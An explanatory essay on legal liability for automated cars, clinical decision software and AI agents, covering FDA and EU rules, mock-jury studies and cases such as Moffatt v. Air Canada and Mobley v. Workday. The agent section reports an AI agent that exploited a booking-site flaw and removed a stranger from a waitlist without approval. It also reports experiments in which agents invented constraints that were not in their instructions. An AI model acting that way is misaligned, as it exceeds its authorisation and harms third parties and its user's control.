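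The 2025 verdict against Tesla over the death of Naibel Benavides partly departed from this pattern. Tesla argued that the driver, George McGee, had overridden the car's control of its speed by pressing the accelerator. A strict test of control at impact could have ended the case against Tesla, but the jury divided the fault and put 67% of it on McGee. Like the participants in the experiments, the jurors blamed the driver more than the manufacturer. But most of the $243 million award is punitive damages for Tesla's conduct alone. The award may be reduced or overturned on appeal, but for now it shows that a manufacturer can owe far more than its share of the fault suggests, even when a human was pressing the accelerator.

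### Widen and Koopman's transfer rules

Widen and Koopman want legislatures to replace the question of who was in control at impact with fixed rules for when responsibility shifts. They start from a legal fiction, the "computer driver". Under the approach in Widen and Koopman (2024), *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle*, the computer driver is negligent whenever it takes less care than an attentive and unimpaired human would in similar circumstances. The manufacturer is responsible for that negligence, as Koopman (2023) explains in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*. An injured pedestrian could then show that the car drove carelessly instead of having to find a flaw in the software.

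Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, distinguish four modes: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. The mode determines whether the human or the computer driver has primary responsibility for avoiding harm. When a person supervises the car, two rules are meant to keep her from becoming a moral crumple zone. The car must monitor her attention effectively, and she must intervene only when she could reasonably be expected to know that she should. When the car hands over control, she cannot be at fault, as a matter of law, during a set part of the transition.

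If the protected period is 10 seconds, the woman in the crash with the van cannot be at fault when the demand comes eight seconds before impact. An attentive human would have seen the van and braked, so the computer driver was negligent and the manufacturer pays. If the demand comes 12 seconds before impact, she may share the fault for the last two seconds, but the computer driver's earlier negligence still counts. In either case, the manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by switching the system off just before impact. Claimants would no longer have to prove a defect, so manufacturers would lose that protection. In return, manufacturers could tell customers exactly when users are responsible, and Widen and Koopman think a car whose user might face prosecution at any moment would be hard to sell.

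The most serious objection concerns the fixed period. Widen and Koopman partly raise it in Jurist, where they ask whether a car might put its driver in a position from which no reasonable person could recover within 10 seconds. Any fixed number will also be too short for some users and longer than others need. The maker's software also determines when the period starts. If issuing a demand has little downside for the maker and makes the user potentially liable 10 seconds later, the maker has a reason to issue one at the slightest doubt. Users who receive many needless demands may start to ignore them.

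Widen and Koopman's rules contain a partial answer. Once the protected period ends, a court may consider whether the user was careless, alongside how the computer driver behaved before the demand, but she is not automatically liable. This works if juries look closely at what she could have done in the time she had. In the Delft experiment, people knew that the driver could do little but still blamed her. If jurors behave the same way, they could assign the user most of the fault as soon as the period ends, and a maker would gain from starting that period as early as possible.

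## Lines drawn by whether a clinician can check the software

A doctor reading a software recommendation in her office usually has more time than a driver who has just received a transition demand, so medical law can require more of her. Decision support is medical software that informs a clinician, who is expected to make the decision. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, US law does not treat decision support as a medical device if it meets four criteria, the last of which is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Its maker can then sell it without the permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device may need.

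### The four criteria

The agency explains how it reads the Act in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding. Exempt software must meet all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published clinical guidelines.
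3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not "rely primarily" on them.

The input criterion excludes much medical AI from the exemption. A program that looks for tumours on a scan is a device however well it explains its results. A "pattern" means repeated measurements, so one laboratory blood glucose result is medical information, but a continuous glucose monitor's stream of readings is a pattern. FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. Its examples put hourly pulse and oxygen readings on the device side and a lung patient's average daily steps on the exempt side.

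The recommendation criterion covers only software for professionals. A program that gives the same advice to patients or their carers is a device, although FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products.

To meet the review criterion, FDA recommends that makers state who should use the software and for which patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The software should also tell doctors what is missing from a patient's record. FDA's examples include two programs that rank approved treatments, one for cancer and one for depression. Both search a database of clinical studies using the patient's diagnosis and demographics. The cancer program gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient, so it is exempt. The depression program does neither, so it is a device. The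 two programs could run the same calculation, and the depression program could become exempt if its maker added this information.

That incentive makes sense if doctors read the documents. But the criterion depends on what the maker intends the software to enable, so a program can meet it even if most of its users never look at the studies. The maker also judges whether its own product passes, since exempt software needs no application to the FDA.

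### What FDA changed between 2022 and 2026

The 2022 version of the guidance, in a transcript published by Innolitics, a medical device software firm, relied heavily on the concept of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions too much. FDA reasoned that doctors are more prone to this bias when software gives a single answer instead of a list, and when a decision is urgent and they have no time to consider anything else. It therefore read the recommendation criterion to exclude software that gave one specific output or supported a time-critical decision. Even a risk score for a particular disease counted as a specific output.

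FDA issued a new version on January 6, 2026, and corrected it on January 29.

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One specific recommendation | Device | Device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Score for a long-term risk | Device | Same leniency, for example for future heart disease |
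| Score for an imminent risk | Device | Device, for example for a heart attack in the next 24 hours |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail the recommendation and review criteria | Fail the review criterion |
| Automation bias | Arises from single answers and from urgency | Arises from urgency |

The change for urgent software is smaller than it looks. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a set of FDA webinar slides, that urgency no longer counts under the recommendation criterion but still counts under the review criterion. The first 2026 version of the guidance kept some of the old wording, which National Law Review suggested might have been an oversight, and the January 29 correction deleted that wording.

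The leniency for single recommendations matters more. FDA still considers the level of automation when it applies the review criterion, but it dropped its earlier statement that a single answer makes automation bias more likely. The guidance doesn't explain why, and it cites no new evidence on how doctors respond to single answers. There is a reasonable argument for the change, since a program that has to add inferior options to its advice could also mislead a doctor. But as National Law Review points out, FDA has not explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

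Leniency is also weaker than exemption. Software that FDA treats leniently is still legally a device, and the agency could change its policy. A decision not to enforce federal rules does not prevent a patient from suing.

### Three products at the line

FDA lists drug-interaction alerts as exempt. These warn a doctor that the drug she is about to prescribe interacts badly with another. The warning is usually based on the drug's official labelling, and FDA recommends a direct link to an up-to-date source. She can check it in a minute, but she may not. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct, because the systems issue so many trivial warnings, but a doctor who dismisses dozens of alerts a day may miss the one that matters. The line works well for the content of an alert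 but doesn't account for how many she receives.

Sepsis warnings are a harder case. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a delay in giving antibiotics can be fatal. Under the guidance, software that analyzes a patient's record and warns of sepsis is a device because it supports a time-critical decision. The safety reason is convincing, since a nurse with minutes to act cannot study a validation report. Yet hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, without FDA clearance. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. FDA first authorized an AI tool for sepsis, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024.

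The third product is a language model that takes a patient's symptoms and laboratory results and returns one diagnosis. The guidance has no separate test for language models. FDA's closest example is software that gives a doctor several possible diagnoses, or only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable", to review and finalise. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against that software. The same model could therefore be covered by this policy for one patient but not the next, depending on how many diagnoses were plausible, and the model itself would determine when to give only one.

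The review criterion is a bigger obstacle. FDA describes a program, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. FDA considers it a device because the doctor cannot see which inputs it used, whether the cases resemble her patients, or which variables influenced the result. A doctor using a general-purpose language model may lack similar information. The model can write an explanation and cite a guideline, which gives her something to check. But the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, so she would be checking whether the answer is defensible, not the software's basis for it. A maker could argue that this is enough under FDA's wording.

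### Who pays when the software is wrong

When a doctor acts on bad advice from software and harms a patient, the most familiar claim is malpractice, or professional negligence. The doctor's malpractice insurer or hospital usually pays. The patient can also sue the software's maker, but the doctor's role gives the maker a defence called the learned intermediary doctrine. American courts developed it for prescription drugs. A drug company generally meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, who is expected to pass on what the patient needs to know.

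The doctrine covers failures to warn but does not excuse a defective design, and courts have little experience applying it to software. It still fits the exemption closely. The documents a maker supplies to meet the review criterion, such as those describing the limits of its data or the groups on which it never tested the algorithm, are also evidence that it warned the doctor. If she had these documents and relied on the software anyway, the patient's lawyer has a stronger case against her.

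Contracts can also shift more of the cost to hospitals and clinicians. Koppel and Kreda (2009) described in *JAMA* how "hold harmless" clauses in contracts for health information software shifted liability to hospitals and clinicians even when they had followed the vendor's instructions. Vendors argued that they do not practise medicine and that clinicians should catch the software's errors. A task force of the American Medical Informatics Association, whose members include clinicians and software specialists, said it was unethical for contracts to excuse vendors from responsibility for their own defects. Like other indemnities, such a clause does not stop the patient from suing the vendor, but the hospital may then have to reimburse the vendor.

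A device maker's liability also depends on which FDA pathway the device took. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The Supreme Court held that federal law barred his state-law claims because the catheter had received premarket approval, FDA's most demanding review. The Court reasoned that a jury should not impose safety requirements that differ from FDA's. Patients can still sue if the maker violated FDA's requirements.

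Most devices go through clearance instead, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed claims over a cleared pacemaker to proceed, largely because showing that a device is equivalent to another does not establish that it is safe.

| Status of the software | What the maker shows FDA before sale | Patient's state-law claims against the maker |
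|---|---|---|
| Exempt decision support | Nothing | Available, but the clinician's role offers a defence |
| Cleared device | Substantial equivalence to an existing device | Mostly available |
| Device with premarket approval | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Mostly barred |

A maker may therefore have reason to avoid regulation or to seek it. Staying exempt saves the cost and delay of review and keeps a clinician between the software and the patient. Premarket approval costs far more but removes most lawsuits, which could be worthwhile for a risky product with many users. Clearance brings the expense of regulation without that immunity, though it may still help persuade hospitals to buy and serve as evidence of care in court. This differs from the liability step in the sensor example because legal risk can fall again at the highest level of regulation.

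In practice, the incentive to seek premarket approval seems weak. The great majority of AI-enabled devices on the American market were cleared, and very few have premarket approval. Clearance requires a comparable earlier device, and once one exists, a maker that wanted the immunity that comes with approval would have to take a slower and more expensive route than its competitors.

### What jurors make of a doctor who overrules the software

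Experiments with mock jurors give some idea of how much risk the clinician carries. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which a representative sample of 2,000 US adults judged the liability of a doctor whose patient was harmed after treatment with help from AI. Each participant read one of four versions of the story, in which the AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice.

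Participants judged the doctor less harshly if she accepted the AI's advice to provide standard care, but rejecting its advice to provide nonstandard care gave her no similar protection. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) had expected the law itself to work differently, arguing that a doctor's safest course was to follow standard care and use AI mainly to confirm it.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked participants to judge a radiologist accused of missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient if the AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms tended to reduce the blame placed on the radiologist.

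That result gives radiologists a reason to agree with the software even when they doubt it, because they will look worse if they overrule it and turn out to be wrong. This works against the independent judgment the American exemption depends on. The result also supports FDA's advice to publish validation results, since a doctor who can show that most of a program's alarms are false has a better explanation for ignoring one. Like the Delft experiment on drivers, both studies measured first reactions to short written cases, and most real claims settle before a jury hears them. But lawyers negotiate those settlements with a jury in mind, so the pattern could still affect what clinicians' insurers pay.

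### IBM and the Cures Act

Software companies helped shape the exemption. IBM wanted to sell its Watson system to help doctors diagnose diseases. According to *This medical supercomputer isn't a pacemaker, IBM tells Congress* (Star Tribune, 2015), a Bloomberg report, the company had spent two years lobbying Congress to keep Watson out of device regulation. It argued that Watson, unlike a pacemaker, should not need lengthy clinical trials to prove it safe and effective. A draft bill from the Republican Fred Upton, who chaired the House committee in charge, would have exempted software like Watson altogether.

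The genomics professor Eric Topol, who used Watson in his research, thought lighter regulation was reasonable because doctors make the final diagnosis. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan wanted clinical trials, as for other devices.

IBM got only part of what it asked for. Congress exempted software that recommends diagnoses or treatments, but only if the professional can review the basis for its advice, which is difficult with an AI system whose workings nobody can fully explain. *The 21st Century Cures Medical Software Provisions* (2017), an analysis by the law firm Akin Gump, concluded that many decision-support functions could still be regulated. Fierce Healthcare (2017), summarising an investigation by the news site STAT, reported that IBM spent $26.4 million on all its lobbying between 2013 and June 2017. IBM said that only a fraction of this concerned health software. Eight of its employees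 were registered to lobby on decision support while the FDA prepared its guidance.

These accounts show IBM trying to avoid the cost and delay of clinical trials, but they do not show it trying to avoid lawsuits. Watson would still have been open to state-law claims under the exemption that IBM wanted. The lobbying is good evidence that a large firm will try to move the line, but weak evidence that IBM did so because of liability.

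### The dispute over FDA's guidance

Debate then turned to how FDA would interpret the Act. Fulmer and Paulsen (2022), in *Clinical Decision Support Software Final Guidance*, another set of FDA slides, report that the agency received 67 comments on its 2019 draft. Commenters suggested changes to the types of software that FDA would leave alone and asked the agency to explain the difference between a "signal" and "medical information". They also asked how a maker could explain a machine-learning system well enough to meet the review criterion.

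The 2022 guidance added explanations and examples but removed the leniency that the draft had proposed. In February 2023 the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group that had already written its own voluntary guidelines, petitioned FDA to withdraw the guidance. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics including the senator who chaired the Senate health committee in early 2026 argued that FDA had added conditions the Act did not contain and was holding back innovation.

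The critics had a point, since the Act's recommendation criterion mentions neither urgency nor single answers. Its review criterion, however, requires that a professional be able to examine the basis for the advice, which someone with no time cannot do. By moving urgency from the recommendation criterion to the review criterion, FDA gave a sound safety rule a stronger legal basis. Its reversal on single answers benefited software makers more. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the 2026 changes as incremental, which is fair for software that was already exempt but less so for software that gives one answer.

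### Europe's Rule 11

European law has no exemption for medical software whose output a doctor can check. The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and its Rule 11 classifies software. A maker can certify a class I product itself, but for any higher class a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices, has to review the maker's work. Under the current rule, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so little medical software is left in class I.

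On December 16, 2025, the European Commission proposed to amend the regulation. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quoted a Commission official as saying the aim was to match the class of software more closely to its clinical risk. *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025), by the law firm Baker McKenzie, predicts that some software would move to a lower class and that its makers would then no longer need a notified body.

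The proposed rule starts from class I and raises the class according to how serious the patient's situation is and whether the software would "drive" or merely "inform" clinical management. COCIR, the trade association for makers of medical imaging, radiotherapy and health software, objected in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) that the promised class I would be nearly empty, because the text places even software for non-serious situations in class IIa. It also warned that companies in its own industry could exploit self-classification by writing "informing" into a product's intended purpose, which determines the classification, to obtain a lower class.

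COCIR proposed to replace the distinction with oversight by a health professional:

| | Critical situation | Serious situation | Non-serious situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without professional oversight | Class III | Class IIb | Class I |
| With professional oversight | Class IIa | Class IIa | Class I |

Software that lets patients look for signs of a stroke or melanoma in smartphone photographs would be class III if they used it alone and class IIa if a professional oversaw it. In class IIa, the maker would avoid the clinical investigation that class III normally requires and face less frequent checks by the notified body. COCIR justifies the lower class by saying that a professional who can reject an output makes harm less likely. It adds that clinical investigations are often poorly suited to diagnostic software, because tests on existing patient data can provide stronger evidence. It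 also notes that the EU's device database contained only three class III software products, all for programming implanted nerve stimulators.

COCIR asks for oversight that is "real and effective", and it poses practical questions, such as whether a professional reviews the output before anyone acts on it. But its definition also includes a doctor who confirms no individual result and instead watches the software's performance over time, for example on a dashboard. That doctor might notice the program getting worse but could not stop it from missing a particular patient's stroke, so for that patient her supervision would be nominal. The rule would also still depend on intended use, so a maker could write "with professional oversight" into its product description as easily as "informing".

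Sepsis software shows how differently the two systems could treat a clinician's oversight. COCIR lists software that predicts sepsis for health professionals as class IIa because a professional oversees it. FDA puts a sepsis alarm on the stricter side of its line because the professional may not have time to oversee it. FDA's reasoning fits an alarm better, but COCIR's could fit a forecast that arrives hours earlier.

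A device's class does not determine who compensates a patient in Europe. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product regardless of its class. A lower class would therefore mainly save COCIR's members the cost of assessment.

The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The member states' governments must also agree.

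### Software that decides alone

Some medical software leaves the clinician nothing to check. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, designed it for primary care offices, where staff take the photographs and the software tells them to refer the patient to an eye specialist or test again in a year. In a trial with 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, it detected 87% of the patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of those who did not.

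Most family doctors are not trained to read retinal photographs. Asking one to approve each result would do little for safety, and it would expose her to a claim over an error she could not have seen. Digital Diagnostics, which carries malpractice insurance, instead accepts liability for the software's diagnosis when a clinic uses the software properly and for its authorised purpose. The doctor remains responsible for acting on the result.

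Like the carmakers' promises, this one covers a narrow and well-tested function. The company also had a commercial reason to make it, since clinics would be less likely to buy a test they could not interpret if they feared liability for it. The system reached the market through a regulatory route for new types of low- or moderate-risk device, so the company cannot count on the immunity that Medtronic had in *Riegel*.

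The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, sorts medical AI into three categories for its billing codes. Assistive software detects relevant data without analyzing it. Augmentative software analyzes or measures the data and gives the doctor a meaningful result to interpret. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches its own conclusion without a doctor's involvement at the time. The autonomous category has three levels. At the lowest, the software's proposals take effect only if a doctor acts on them, and at the highest, the software starts treatment unless a doctor objects.

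These categories describe the work and do not assign liability. In a separate 2019 policy, however, the AMA holds that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage the risk of system failure or misdiagnosis, and should accept liability for it and carry suitable insurance. The AMA also wants anyone who forces a doctor to use AI, and so prevents her from reducing the risk, to bear the resulting liability. Its members would pay less under both rules, and the first also makes the party that can improve the software pay for its errors.

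Under the policy, developers face much more liability for autonomous software than for augmentative software. A developer could avoid the added liability by requiring a doctor to approve each result, but the approval would be useful only if the doctor could judge the result. A radiologist can judge a result from a chest X-ray, but a family doctor may not be able to judge one from a retinal photograph. In that case, the autonomous version may be safer and may more accurately reflect who is making the decision.

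In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions without a doctor's approval for each one. The trial covers about 190 common medicines and excludes drugs such as opioids and stimulants. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software may act alone in that class. Doctronic obtained a malpractice policy that covers the AI system. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, warned that AI without input from doctors poses serious risks to patients and physicians.

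Doctronic reported that its software's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. This agreement is encouraging but does not measure harm. Someone asking for a routine renewal may have developed a new condition that makes an old drug dangerous, and the software has to detect that by asking the right questions. Renewals are still a reasonable place to start, since a doctor has already chosen the drug and many patients stop taking medicines because they cannot get a timely appointment.

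During the first 250 renewals, a doctor can stop a bad decision and may share the blame for missing one. After that, a harmed patient has no reviewing doctor to sue, and the company's insurance becomes the obvious source of compensation. Utah can waive its own rules on who may prescribe, but it cannot waive federal device law, and the Cures Act's exemption for decision support covers only software for health professionals. Software that deals directly with patients therefore cannot rely on that exemption, even for decisions a doctor could easily check.

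## Software that acts for someone: tool, agent or independent actor

When an AI agent runs an errand for a private person, usually nobody is watching. In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported on a man it called Andrew, who had asked an agent to book him into gym classes. According to The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*, the agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant built on Anthropic's Claude model. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes how the agent found a flaw in the booking software and used it to reserve classes months beyond the system's normal limit.

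Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agent's reply that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent said it had "tested" this by removing the person in first place, and that Andrew was now third. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), noted that he had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

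The actual harm was the loss of a place in a queue. To see who would pay for a larger harm, suppose the booking company spends $5,000 finding out what else the agent changed. *Acting with AI* (2026) examines who acts in such a case: the person who gave the instruction, the developer who built the agent's abilities, or the system that chose how to proceed.

### Three legal pictures

The law could treat the agent as Andrew's tool. Its actions would then count as his, and he would pay if he was careless, for example by giving it an open-ended goal and never checking its work. The developer would pay if somebody proved the product was defective. If Andrew took reasonable care and nobody could prove a defect, the booking company would bear its own loss.

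The law could also treat the software as Andrew's agent in the legal sense, meaning someone who acts for another person, the principal, and whose acts can bind that person. An employer, for instance, pays for harm an employee causes while doing the job, even if the employer was careful. Under this approach the deployer pays, and in the gym case Andrew is both user and deployer. The booking company would have to show that the removal fell within the task he set.

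The removal did what Andrew wanted, which suggests that it was part of the task. But he had only asked whether something was possible, not told the agent to remove anyone. A court would also have to extend a rule developed for employers to a private person, and people who hire independent contractors are generally not liable for their contractors' carelessness.

Finally, the law could treat the agent as an independent actor responsible for its own conduct. It has no money, so unless the law required somebody to fund or insure it, the booking company would recover nothing.

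| Picture | Who pays the $5,000 | What the booking company has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Andrew or the developer | Andrew was careless, or the product was defective |
| Representative | Andrew | The removal fell within the task he set |
| Independent actor | Nobody, unless the agent has funds or insurance | The agent itself was at fault |

American contract law already treats software much like a human representative. Gervais and Nay (2026) point out in *The Phantom Agent* that two statutes on electronic transactions recognise contracts formed by "electronic agents", even if no human reviews the deal at the time. A firm that authorises software to buy supplies is bound by the purchase. The law on harm to strangers is less settled, and here software differs from a human representative. A human assistant who broke into a booking system would be personally liable along with the employer,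 and might lose the job. Software faces neither consequence, so any incentive to be careful has to come from the people behind it.

### The autonomy defence

A defendant who prefers the independent-actor picture can argue as follows:

1. The AI did something that the defendant neither instructed nor could have foreseen.
2. The harmful act was therefore the AI's act and not the defendant's.
3. The defendant does not answer for the AI's acts.

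It follows that the defendant owes nothing. This is the autonomy defence, and the main replies to it attack different steps.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia declined to treat an airline's chatbot as an independent actor. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight for his grandmother's funeral, and the chatbot told him that he could apply for a bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada refused the discount because he had not applied before flying. It argued that it was not liable for information from its representatives, including the chatbot, and that the chatbot had linked to the correct policy. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages and fees, reasoning that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot.

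The phrase "separate legal entity" was the tribunal's own summary of what the airline's argument about its chatbot amounted to, though many accounts of the case, including the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), attribute the claim to the airline. The case is therefore weaker evidence that companies are eager to blame their machines than its fame suggests. It was also an easy case, because the airline had given its own customer wrong information on its own website. Andrew's agent, by contrast, removed a stranger to whom nobody had promised anything.

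Australian courts have also held a company responsible for its software. The hotel comparison site Trivago used an algorithm that favoured offers from the booking sites that paid it most over the cheapest offers. The Federal Court found that this misled consumers, and in 2022 it ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million in penalties, according to the law firm Astris Law.

Gervais and Nay reject both the second and third steps. They argue that courts have never had to find a mind behind an act to assign responsibility for it. Courts convict corporations of crimes, though corporations have no minds. An employer is responsible for an employee's unexpected choices because the employer delegated them. On this view, more autonomy is a reason to hold the principal responsible, since the principal took the risk of giving the software wide discretion and usually knows more about it than the people who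 deal with it.

They also ran two experiments that bear on whether such behaviour is foreseeable. In 50 trials, an agent had to build a web server with a login system while the test environment failed in random ways, such as missing software, blocked files or corrupted settings. The agent changed its methods but never its goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. Someone who deploys an agent can predict that it will look for a workaround when it is blocked, though perhaps not which one.

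That is roughly what happened at the gym. But the server task was harmless, so the result does not show how often an agent will damage someone else's interests to reach its goal. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the experiments and first evaluated the results with little human steering. Gervais and Nay treat this as further evidence of autonomy, but it is also a reason for someone else to repeat the work.

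*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion through economics. Herbosch argues that AI agents mostly resemble traditional products and tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, needs targeted changes rather than a new system. For example, courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical malpractice cases, where it may be unclear whether better treatment would have saved the patient.

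### What California banned and what it left

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The law thus leaves the first step of the argument at least partly open. If Andrew lived in California, he could not argue that the agent acted alone, but he could say that nobody would expect a booking assistant to break into anything, and that the booking company had left its cancellation function open to anyone. The claim that nobody would expect a break-in will become less convincing as more such incidents make the news.

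The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego and the Organization for Social Media Safety sponsored the bill. The Organization for Social Media Safety worried that companies would spend decades in court arguing that AI itself was responsible for harm to children. The committee's staff knew of no defendant who had succeeded with that argument. Unions and consumer groups supported the bill, as did Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members bring claims for injured people.

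The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce told the committee that they understood the bill's purpose but worried that a court might read it as banning all evidence about an AI system, including evidence that somebody else was at fault. In the California Assembly, TechNet and another industry group, Chamber of Progress, had argued that the bill was premature and would increase liability. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 316* (2025) gives some support to the claim about liability, as it warns that removing a defence may help plaintiffs win and encourage them to file more suits.

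The Senate amended the bill on September 2, 2025, to protect the evidence that TechNet and the Chamber were worried about. *Request for Signature* (Children's Advocacy Institute, 2025), a letter to the governor, states that the amendments removed the opposition. Companies lost an argument that had never won a case and kept a more important one, foreseeability, which is central to most negligence claims. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the law firm Jones Walker, calls the statute narrow and notes that it does not create strict liability.

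A victim in California therefore still has to prove a case in the ordinary way. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see the technology as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing or monitoring its system. Anat Lior, another law professor, thinks courts can sometimes infer fault without examining the software, as when an autonomous car runs a red light.

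### When "agent" reached the vendor

Air Canada would have benefited if the tribunal had seen its chatbot as independent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Workday stood to benefit if the court saw its software as a tool. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and every one rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination instead of suing the employers.

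Workday argued that it only supplied software and that its customers controlled the hiring. But federal discrimination law covers an employer's "agents" as well as the employer. The US agency that enforces these laws filed a brief supporting Mobley. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that he could proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent, because employers had allegedly delegated the rejection of candidates to it. She distinguished Workday's alleged role from that of a spreadsheet or an email program, which carries out an employer's own choices. In May 2025, she allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, open to other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

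Here "agent" means the company, and the software is evidence of what customers had delegated to the company. The more of the decision the software made, the stronger the case for suing its vendor. In the autonomy defence, by contrast, the defendant uses the same fact to escape liability. Vendors therefore have a reason to describe their products as tools that only rank or recommend, and to have a recruiter confirm each rejection, even if only nominally. The ruling does not release the employers, so the label "agent" here adds a defendant.

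### Legal personality for machines

In February 2017, the European Parliament formally asked the European Commission to consider treating the most sophisticated autonomous robots as independent actors, with the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. This was one of a long list of legal options for robots, which also included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund could have had their liability limited.

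More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter in 2018 against giving robots legal personality. Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor who signed it, told Politico that legal personality was a way for manufacturers to avoid responsibility. The charge is fair if the robot has no assets, because a victim could collect nothing from it. It is less convincing if the robot must carry insurance that covers the harm. But then the insurance protects the victim, and the law could require it without making the robot a person. In 2020 the European Parliament itself said that AI systems should not have legal personality.

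Gervais and Nay call legal personality a "blunt instrument" that could shift blame away from the people who control a system and might also suggest that the system has rights. They partly concede the argument of some legal scholars that a legal person is only a bundle of rules, and that if those rules make developers and deployers pay, it matters little whether the software is also called a person.

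A version of the problem could arise under existing law. According to Gervais and Nay, an AI system can already run a limited liability company in several American states without continuous human oversight. If such a company caused harm, the victim's first claim would be against the company, whose owners are ordinarily not liable for its debts. Whether Andrew could collect his $5,000 would then depend on how much money the company had.

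### Who would pay under the new proposals

Several proposals would settle the question by specifying in advance who pays. The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would create a federal product liability claim for AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, summarises a model bill for American states in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026).

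EU member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the new product liability directive into national law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion AI liability directive for claims based on fault. In February 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament steering the proposal, opposed the withdrawal.

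| Proposal | Who pays by default | What changes the payer or eases proof | Is autonomy defined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developer | Deployer pays if it substantially modifies or intentionally misuses the product, or if the developer cannot be made to pay; courts may infer a defect from the circumstances | No |
| Future of Life Institute bill | Developer of a frontier model, as its manufacturer | Somebody else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably | No |
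| EU product liability directive | Manufacturer, including a software maker | Courts presume a defect if the defendant withholds evidence, and may presume one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult | No, but the ability to keep learning counts in judging a defect |
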